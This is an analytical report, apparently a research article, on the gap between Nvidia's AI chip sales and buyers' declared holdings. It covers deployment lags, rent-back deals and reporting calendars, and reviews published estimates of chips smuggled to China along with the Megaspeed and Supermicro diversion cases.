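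Later deployments showed that buyers could install chips quickly once they had somewhere to put them. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter of 2025, more than twice the previous quarter's total. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site grew from 250,000 H100e in September 2025 to about 510,000 in March 2026. Microsoft went on to nearly double its quarterly spending on short-lived assets within a year, which suggests it didn't expect its chips to stay in storage.

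This makes a large and permanent pile of unused chips unlikely, but a backlog of weeks or months is still possible. CoreWeave and Abilene held only a small part of what Nvidia had sold, and no hyperscaler publishes the number of chips it has waiting. Epoch AI had to infer the number even for CoreWeave. Its estimates of CoreWeave's total and deployed fleets differ by about 23,000 chips, or 4% of the total.

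Power is still a constraint. The 2.05 million chips Nvidia sold in the latest quarter would need about 4.6 gigawatts if they were all B300s. That is more than the capacity of a 4.25-gigawatt site planned in Ohio, where OpenAI is to be the tenant. The first of the site's nine phases is due in Nvidia's fiscal 2029. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments there. It has also signed $20 billion of leases on unfinished data centres and expects to pass those leases on to others. Nvidia would have little reason to take on such commitments if its customers could easily find enough buildings themselves.

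### Chips that Nvidia rents back

Nvidia also rents computing capacity from companies that buy its chips. As of July 2026, it had committed $29 billion to cloud services for its own research, including work on its open AI models. Under a further $36 billion of agreements, AI cloud companies buy Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from them. These companies can instead rent that capacity to other customers at better prices, which reduces Nvidia's commitment.

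These deals don't make any chips disappear, though they may help Nvidia sell more. The cloud company owns the chips and should declare them. The unexplained difference would be too small only if Nvidia, as the user, declared them as well.

The commitments give a rough idea of how many chips could be counted twice. About $8 billion of the $29 billion falls in fiscal 2028. At Epoch AI's assumed rent of $3 an hour, renting a Blackwell for a year costs about $26,300, so $8 billion would rent about 300,000 of them. The other agreements add $6 billion that year, or up to 230,000 chips if no other customer takes the capacity.

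Chips that Nvidia keeps for itself cause a similar error, because they never appear in its sales. If Nvidia declared them, they would raise the declared total and hide an equal number of missing chips elsewhere. Epoch AI knows of no large data centres that Nvidia owns, but the company has signed $25 billion of leases that have not started, mainly on data centres for designing and testing its products. An inspector should leave chips that Nvidia never sold out of the comparison, or add them to both sides.

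### Old and broken chips

Owners don't have to announce when they scrap a chip, so analysts have to guess. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 GPUs from 2022 during the following year, and that it will retire none in 2026 because older chips are still in demand. Neither assumption comes from a published count.

For recent chips, retirement is probably a small part of the total. Perhaps half of AI computing capacity ever sold is less than a year old, and owners have little reason to scrap chips they can still rent out. But some new chips fail. Nvidia used $401 million of its warranty reserve in the July 2026 quarter. A B200 costs an estimated $6,400 to make, so that would pay for about 63,000 replacements, or nearly 4% of the chips Nvidia sold that quarter. The true number is probably much lower, since the reserve also covers repairs and other products.

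A warranty replacement doesn't change the number of chips an owner has, provided the broken one goes back to Nvidia. But if an owner reports that a chip failed after the warranty expired, only the chip itself or proof of its destruction can show whether that is true.

### Calendars

Nvidia's latest quarter ended on 25 October 2026, while Alphabet's and Microsoft's ended on 30 September. If owners declared their holdings on 30 September and an inspector compared them with Nvidia's sales up to 25 October, the chips sold in those 25 days, about 560,000 at the current rate, would seem to be missing.

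Nvidia's quarters also vary in length. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, so its last quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027, has 14 instead of the usual 13. The extra week adds about 160,000 chips at the current rate. This doesn't affect a running total, but an analyst who expected a normal quarter could mistake those chips for growth.

The table below uses sales rates from the second half of 2026. "Raises" marks a cause that makes the unexplained difference look larger than it is, and "lowers" marks one that makes it look smaller. Adding the sizes together would double-count time in a buyer's storage, because the lag between sale and installation already includes it.

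| Cause | Effect on the unexplained difference | Likely size | Record that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between sale and installation | Raises | 790,000 chips at five weeks, 2.05 million at one quarter | Server makers' shipping records and buyers' receiving reports |
| Nvidia's finished stock | None if sales come from revenue; raises if the count starts from production | About 480,000 chips in July 2026 | Nvidia's stock count by model |
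| Chips in buyers' storage | Raises if owners declare only installed chips | Unknown for hyperscalers; about 23,000 at CoreWeave at the end of 2025 | Inventory logs that include warehouses |
| Chips Nvidia rents back | Lowers if both owner and user declare them | Up to about 530,000 chips in fiscal 2028 | Rental contracts that identify the owner |
| Chips Nvidia keeps for its own use | Lowers if Nvidia declares them | Unknown | Nvidia's asset register |
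| Retired or broken chips | Raises | Unknown, probably small for recent chips | Serial numbers with proof of return or destruction |
| Different reporting dates | Raises if declarations are older than the sales figures | About 560,000 chips for 25 days | Declarations dated to the end of Nvidia's quarter |

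## What have published estimates of chips diverted to China concluded?

Some of the chips missing from honest buyers' data centres have gone to China, against American export rules, and three groups have estimated how many. Their estimates are the closest anyone has come to measuring the unexplained difference between chip sales and declared holdings, but diverted chips are not necessarily undeclared. A Chinese company could declare its smuggled chips to inspectors, and selling them is not illegal in China.

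### Three estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first estimate. Their *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the count to the end of 2025 and reached 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100e for the same two years, or about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

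Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, but the year must be 2026, because Zakaria discusses the Supermicro smuggling charges of March 2026.

The table follows Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
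| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in the number of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 24% more chips than CNAS but 54% more capacity, because it assumes that about 83% of the chips were Hoppers, while CNAS assumed about 67% and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that roughly half the chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes, and that each Blackwell is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e.

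### Counting the sellers

CNAS estimated the number of smuggled chips without a direct count, using reports from six news outlets, a Chinese founder's guess that the country held more than 100,000 H100s, and 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for loose cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several brokers may have advertised the same servers, and some may have had no servers to sell.

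The 140,000 estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large lots from server makers or chip makers, and re-export some of the chips. The simulation's inputs include the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

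Epoch AI borrowed part of this approach for its "resale" route, which multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year. The number of sellers is based on news reports. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted sellers.

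Sales per seller are much less certain. Epoch AI, following CNAS, uses a 95% range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The evidence is mostly remarks by traders, such as one who said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time and another who described a single order of 2,000. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives a rough figure for 2024:

75 sellers × 1,565 chips = about 118,000 chips

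Some buyers arrange their own imports, and reporters are less likely to hear of those. Epoch AI assumes that a median of 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers who could be found, so:

118,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 144,000 chips

The low ends of the two ranges would give under 8,000 chips before that last step, and the high ends would give 1.8 million. How much these extremes matter depends on whether sellers have good and bad years at the same time. Epoch AI assumes they partly do, with a shock common to the whole market and separate variation for each seller.

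For the months after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, Epoch AI allows for much larger sellers, selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year, because the Financial Times found that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of Nvidia chips in about three months. One dealer accounted for almost $400 million. A distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a copy of that report, said there was "no shortage" and compared the trade to a seafood market.

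### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's other route starts outside China, with allegations that someone diverted chips in 2024 or 2025. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e:

| Alleged case | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | 111,000 |
| Aperia, another Singapore cloud company | 10,000 |
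| Nine smaller cases and rounding | 20,000 |

The first two make up 89% of the total, while the smallest involves a college student with six chips. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed in 2025. It then applies a general discount for accuracy, with a median of 80%.

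The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that journalists and prosecutors have found. With the middle of each range, the sum goes roughly like this:

Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 55,000

Other cases: 30,000

Total after the accuracy discount: 191,000 × 0.8 = 153,000 H100e

Total at 25% detection: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100e

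Epoch AI's own median for this route is lower, about 530,000. A difference of this size is not surprising, because Epoch AI also discounts the smaller cases one by one, and multiplying the medians of a simulation's inputs doesn't give exactly the median of its output.

Everything now depends on the 25%. The same 153,000 H100e would imply very different totals at other rates:

| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
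|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10–80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10–60%. The discrepancy has relatively little effect on the estimate of diverted chips, because raising the rate from 60% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 64,000 H100e, compared with an increase of more than 900,000 when the rate falls from 25% to 10%.

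The median reflects figures for tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI prefers these to drug smuggling because catching a repeat chip smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments, much as catching a fraudster can expose earlier fraud. That seems right, but tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to learn what their ordinary checks miss, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI servers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence isn't strong enough to choose between 10% and 80%.

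It is more confident about the minimum, calling it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. But the combined 90% range from its model starts at 290,000, which leaves about a one-in-twenty chance of a lower figure. The range for the diversion route alone starts at 180,000. If the detection rate is high, the discounts for doubtful cases lower the estimate by more than the allowance for undiscovered cases raises it.

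### Why the combined figure is near the higher one

The diversion route gives a median of 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the resale route gives 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion route because indictments specify quantities for some of its cases. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than one would expect from that weighting, since the midpoint of the two medians is 615,000.

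This is because Epoch AI averages the random draws, not the medians, and both sets of draws have a long tail of high values. Suppose the diversion draw is at its median of 530,000. If the resale draw is also at its median, 700,000, the average is 615,000. A resale draw at the top of its range, 2.3 million, raises that average by 800,000, but one at the bottom, 230,000, lowers it by only 235,000. Over many draws, this raises the median result.

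Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw from one estimate is often paired with a low draw from the other. This is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But five of the cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables, and the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in China may include some from the Supermicro case. The true range is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

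### How independent the estimates are

All three medians are in the hundreds of thousands, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. For 2024, ChinaTalk used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. It then added its own estimate of 312,000 for 2025, which came from a simulation similar to CNAS's. If it had used Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure, 103,000 H100e, its total would have been 415,000.

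ChinaTalk added the lower ends of its ranges for the two years to get 193,500, and the upper ends to get 1,345,000. The resulting 90% range is too wide unless an error in one year's estimate always comes with a matching error in the other's.

The estimates also draw on the same few news stories. CNAS and Epoch AI both cite an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million and another order worth $103 million. Much of this reporting came from one outlet, The Information. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen described the outlet's interviews with people in eight smuggling networks, each of which showed evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the $120 million order, eight such deals would amount to at least 16,000 H100s.

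A single new case can change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's simulation estimated 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro charges became public and 312,000 afterwards. The same case makes up half of Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI's diversion method is still the most independent part of the three estimates, because it starts from specific allegations rather than a count of sellers.

### Accounts played no part

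The three groups used indictments, journalism and market listings to estimate how many chips were diverted. None of them subtracted known holdings from Nvidia's revenue, and they used sales data for little more than the mix of models and the timing.

Epoch AI's ownership data show why subtraction would not have worked. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in how it handled Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated the "Other" group of owners and the world total by around 1 million H100e. That is about 1.5 times the median estimate of all chips smuggled into China in two years. Two weeks later, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the data, using its separate estimate.

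*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of hardware as in the Supermicro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100e. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and customs offices can classify the same goods differently, so the gap is not a direct count of smuggled chips. But it does not depend on sellers' claims or an assumed detection rate, and it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands easier to believe.

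Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures alone. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It counted only chips named in the documents, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

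### China's total capacity

How much the smuggled chips matter depends on what else China has. ChinaTalk's estimate, which covers the period to the end of 2025, is the most detailed by source:

| Source | H100e | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
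| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria calls remote use "the mother of all uncertainties". Remote use is generally legal, and most of the chips involved would belong in the declarations of cloud companies outside China. Excluding those chips, the total is about 1.8 million H100e, a quarter of it smuggled. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate, the smuggled share rises to roughly a third, and at the top of Epoch AI's range it would be a majority.

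Counting smuggled chips also changes which company ranks as China's largest source of AI computing power. When Epoch AI launched its ownership data, which did not yet include smuggled chips, it noted that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's chips come to about 701,000 H100e and Nvidia's legal sales to 441,000. Adding the smuggled chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, would raise Nvidia's total to about 890,000.

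In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated China's capacity from how much computing its AI companies need. Corvino also reached about 2.8 million H100e, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging, but Corvino admits to a lot of guesswork, and an estimate of demand doesn't show whether the chips were smuggled, rented or made in China. The total would be the same if smuggling were half as large and remote use made up the difference.

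*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that China had 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025. The apparent conflict with the estimate above is mostly a difference of units. Counted as individual chips, the models in ChinaTalk's list and the smuggled chips total about 4.8 million, many of them slow H20s and Ascends. The customs-based data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also seem compatible, since they show about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 ending up in China, including what China makes itself.

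A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaflops (10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025. That would be about 800,000 H100e if the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if it is for 16-bit. The reader didn't specify which, so an inspector who guessed wrong would misread China's declared capacity by a factor of two.

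### Nvidia's denial and the case for doubt

Nvidia long maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*). That position ended on 3 December 2026, when Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China.

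Huang conceded less than some headlines suggested. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and never knowingly diverted chips, and he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) claims more than its quoted evidence supports, which is that Huang told House investigators he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. The testimony establishes that smuggling happens but does not help estimate how much.

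There are reasonable grounds for thinking the estimates are too high. Among the large cases, the evidence is weakest for Megaspeed. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the company's chips after visiting more warehouses, though it hasn't said how many it found there. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the rough total for the diversion route falls from 612,000 H100e to about 430,000. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Some of the chips that did reach China may also be of limited use, since Nvidia won't service them and, as Zakaria notes, it is unclear how well other engineers can.

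Several kinds of evidence, including criminal charges, photographs of the goods and the customs gap, still point to the smuggling of at least tens of thousands of chips. Estimates of several hundred thousand depend largely on assumptions about how much smuggling has gone undetected, and a sceptic would have as much evidence for a detection rate of 60% as Epoch AI has for 25%.

### What has changed in 2026

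The three estimates stop at the end of 2025, and no comparable estimate covers 2026 yet, but new allegations have appeared. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange the shipment of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, through Chinese companies. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of the chips were also Megaspeed purchases. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to her.

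If the 240,000 chips were all real and none were already on Epoch AI's list of cases, the list would grow from 157,000 chips to almost 400,000. The detection rate should then rise too, because at least some of these chips presumably belong to the undetected smuggling that Epoch AI had already allowed for. If the rate stayed at 25%, the same formula, including its accuracy discount, would add nearly 770,000 chips to the estimate. A fixed rate makes the estimate rise too much after every large discovery.

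Legal sales have changed the incentives for smuggling, though less than one might expect. The United States began to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025, and in March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia was starting up production for Chinese customers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Grunewald estimated on 11 November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. Nvidia's results a week later suggest a higher number, since the $2.4 billion of Hopper products it shipped there in the October quarter would have been enough for 80,000 to 109,000 H200s at Epoch AI's 2025 prices.

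A company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for them, but it still can't buy Blackwells legally. The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026) reports that a server with eight B300s, which are Blackwell chips, now sells in China for more than double its American price. Epoch AI recorded markups of about 28% to just over 100% in earlier deals.

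A higher markup earns smugglers more per server, but it doesn't mean that they are moving more servers. Tighter enforcement would also raise the price by making servers scarce, and The Star adds that buyers may struggle to find one at all. Some of the chips may not stay in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

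## What happened when records were compared with chips on site?

The worldwide estimates of diverted chips depend on how much smuggling has gone undetected. An inspector can check a single buyer more directly by comparing the chips it received with the chips on its premises. Two recent cases come close to this. Reporters compared a Singapore company's imports with Nvidia's list of the company's hardware, and American prosecutors compared a buyer's purchases with its capacity to use them.

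### 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 listed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, 7Road, and had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises an investigation Bloomberg published in December 2025.

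Bloomberg found from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, compiled by Big Trade Data, that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia staff visited the data centres and listed the servers and racks that belonged to Megaspeed. These were equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to the Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

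Confusion between chips and dies is unlikely to explain the mismatch. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That is about $44,900 each, a normal price for a GB300, so the customs figures apparently count whole chips, not dies.

Most of the missing chips seem to be Blackwells. *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, another summary of the investigation, reports that Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, these figures conflict. Megaspeed would have imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, yet Nvidia would have found more than 80,000. They fit together well if it refers to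 value:

$2.3 billion ÷ $45,000 = about 51,000 Blackwells

$2.3 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 85,000 older chips

On this reading, Nvidia found nearly all the older chips but very few of the Blackwells. The missing 37% would then account for more than half of the computing capacity Megaspeed imported.

### Innocent explanations

Timing may explain part of the gap. The customs total runs to the end of November 2025, so it should include that month's 17,544 GB300s. Nvidia had probably made most of its visits by mid-November, when it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything in place. If the GB300s arrived after the visits, about 32,500 chips are still unexplained.

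Those could have been in storage. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that American officials found Megaspeed's Nvidia products still in boxes at a technology park in Malaysia. Microsoft has also had chips it couldn't use because it lacked a building with power. But most of Megaspeed's Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg published, while CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from chips after buying them. At Epoch AI's assumed rent of $3 an hour and 80% usage, leaving 32,500 Blackwells idle for six months would have cost Megaspeed roughly $340 million in lost income, though a delayed data centre could have forced it to do so.

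The customs records may also be wrong. Servers that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' figures, and Megaspeed may have returned some hardware or legally sold it to another company in the region. The published accounts give no evidence of any of this, but an inspector would have to rule it out.

Other errors could make the true gap larger than 50,000. The import figures are minimums, and trade databases can miss a lot. Using another database, ImportGenius, the New York Times traced nearly $2 billion of Megaspeed purchases, less than half of Bloomberg's total. The November shipment explains only $0.8 billion of that difference. Nvidia's list is also uncertain. Nvidia told the American government that it had visited sites run by eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

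Sources disagree about what the 86,000 represents. Stanciuc describes it as Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, while the passage that Epoch AI quotes describes hardware that Nvidia found at the sites. If Stanciuc is right, the shortfall would mean that Nvidia did not know about 50,000 chips its partners had sold, rather than that it failed to find them. The passage Epoch AI quotes is probably more reliable because it is closer to the original report.

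### Has anyone found the missing chips?

No public count accounts for the outstanding chips. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". In December, after visits to separate warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but declined to say whether the chips there matched the number outstanding. A year later Nvidia was still describing the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia may well have found the chips, but outsiders can't confirm this without a count from the warehouses.

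Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 December 2025 it said that Nvidia, the US Commerce Department and Malaysia's trade ministry had inspected or reviewed it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Malaysia's ministry said at the time that it had no clear evidence of violations. Neither Megaspeed nor the ministry gave a chip count. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired outside lawyers to investigate the press reports, which it says lack "verifiable evidence" (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026)).

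Bloomberg did not find clear evidence that the chips had gone to China either. Epoch AI discounts the case more heavily than the Supermicro one because press reports are weaker evidence than an indictment, which seems reasonable. The November shipment is a reason to lower Epoch AI's upper estimate of 50,000 chips, and the two operators' denials are a reason to raise it.

### The inquiries of 2026

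The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed on 16 November that they were investigating Megaspeed. Commerce had opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singapore police carried out a check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. Their statement announced no charges and gave no chip count.

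The no-sell list did not keep new chips from Megaspeed, which received the 17,544 GB300s five months later. They may have come from a server maker. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that internal Megaspeed records include an $804 million GB300 order from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server company on an American blacklist. The order's value is within about 2% of the import's, so the two may be the same purchase.

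Reuters reviewed these records, which cover 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025 and total $13.3 billion. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a copy of the Reuters report with a headline in Singapore dollars, says the records do not show any hardware reaching China. The records include customers' deposits and loans as well as equipment orders, so the same machine could appear once when a customer reserved it and again when Megaspeed bought it. The $8.7 billion gap between the records and the $4.6 billion of imports therefore should not be treated as missing hardware.

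Two entries suggest how a company with $5.7 million could buy so much. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, agreed to a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440. The contracts were for computing power from data centres outside China, which American rules largely allowed at the time. Both amounts work out at about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack with 72 Blackwells. If the systems were such racks, the two entries cover about 76,000 chips, about 50% more than the 51,000 Blackwells estimated above. Some of these systems may never have arrived, so contracts are a poor substitute for a count.

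On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and six firms it regards as Megaspeed affiliates. American companies now need a licence to supply them, and the government usually refuses to grant one (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The department acted on concerns about possible diversion, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips.

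Most of the news coverage that month was about people. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation. The board reinstated him 11 days later. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspect Alice Huang of working for China, which China denies and Reuters could not verify. She left Megaspeed in August 2025. Singapore has been investigating her and the company since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, not espionage (Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026)).

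None of this shows where the chips are. The relationship does weaken Nvidia's inspections as evidence, though they already had a drawback because Nvidia was checking on its own customer. *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), a Kagi News summary of other outlets' reports, reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors had found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang.

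The separate press allegation that Alice Huang helped move 240,000 banned chips into China doesn't explain the missing 50,000. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* describes the 240,000 as mostly H100s and H200s, while the chips Nvidia didn't find at Megaspeed's data centres seem to be mostly Blackwells.

### Supermicro servers and a buyer without room for them

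The Supermicro case has gone further in court. American prosecutors filed charges against Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun on 17 March 2026 and unsealed the charges two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant.

The Department of Justice alleges that an unnamed firm, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of the company's servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly used false records to present Company-1 as the end user. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers, and most of them went to China through brokers.

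The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought, though news reports often treat all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors put a specific figure only on the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion with about 80,000 chips, so $510 million would be about 16,000. The word "most" in the indictment implies that the total diverted was worth more than $1.25 billion.

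Reuters reported in May 2026 that Bloomberg had identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and prosecutors have not confirmed the identification. Epoch AI thinks Company-1 and Megaspeed are different companies, so the two cases probably don't involve the same chips.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice. Liaw denies the charges. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro that might matter to his defence. Chang was a fugitive when Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported the arrests in March. Sun's plea is strong evidence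 that a smuggling scheme existed, but it doesn't establish that Liaw took part or that the full amount alleged is correct.

### Could the accounts have raised the alarm?

Nvidia's revenue would not have revealed either case. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports was about 1% of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2024 to 2026. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Tom Cotton put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for a year (Cotton, 2025), far below the 10% at which Nvidia has to disclose a customer. Even if Nvidia had received the full $2.5 billion price of the Supermicro servers, that would have been about 1% of the revenue it assigns to American customers for fiscal 2025 and 2026.

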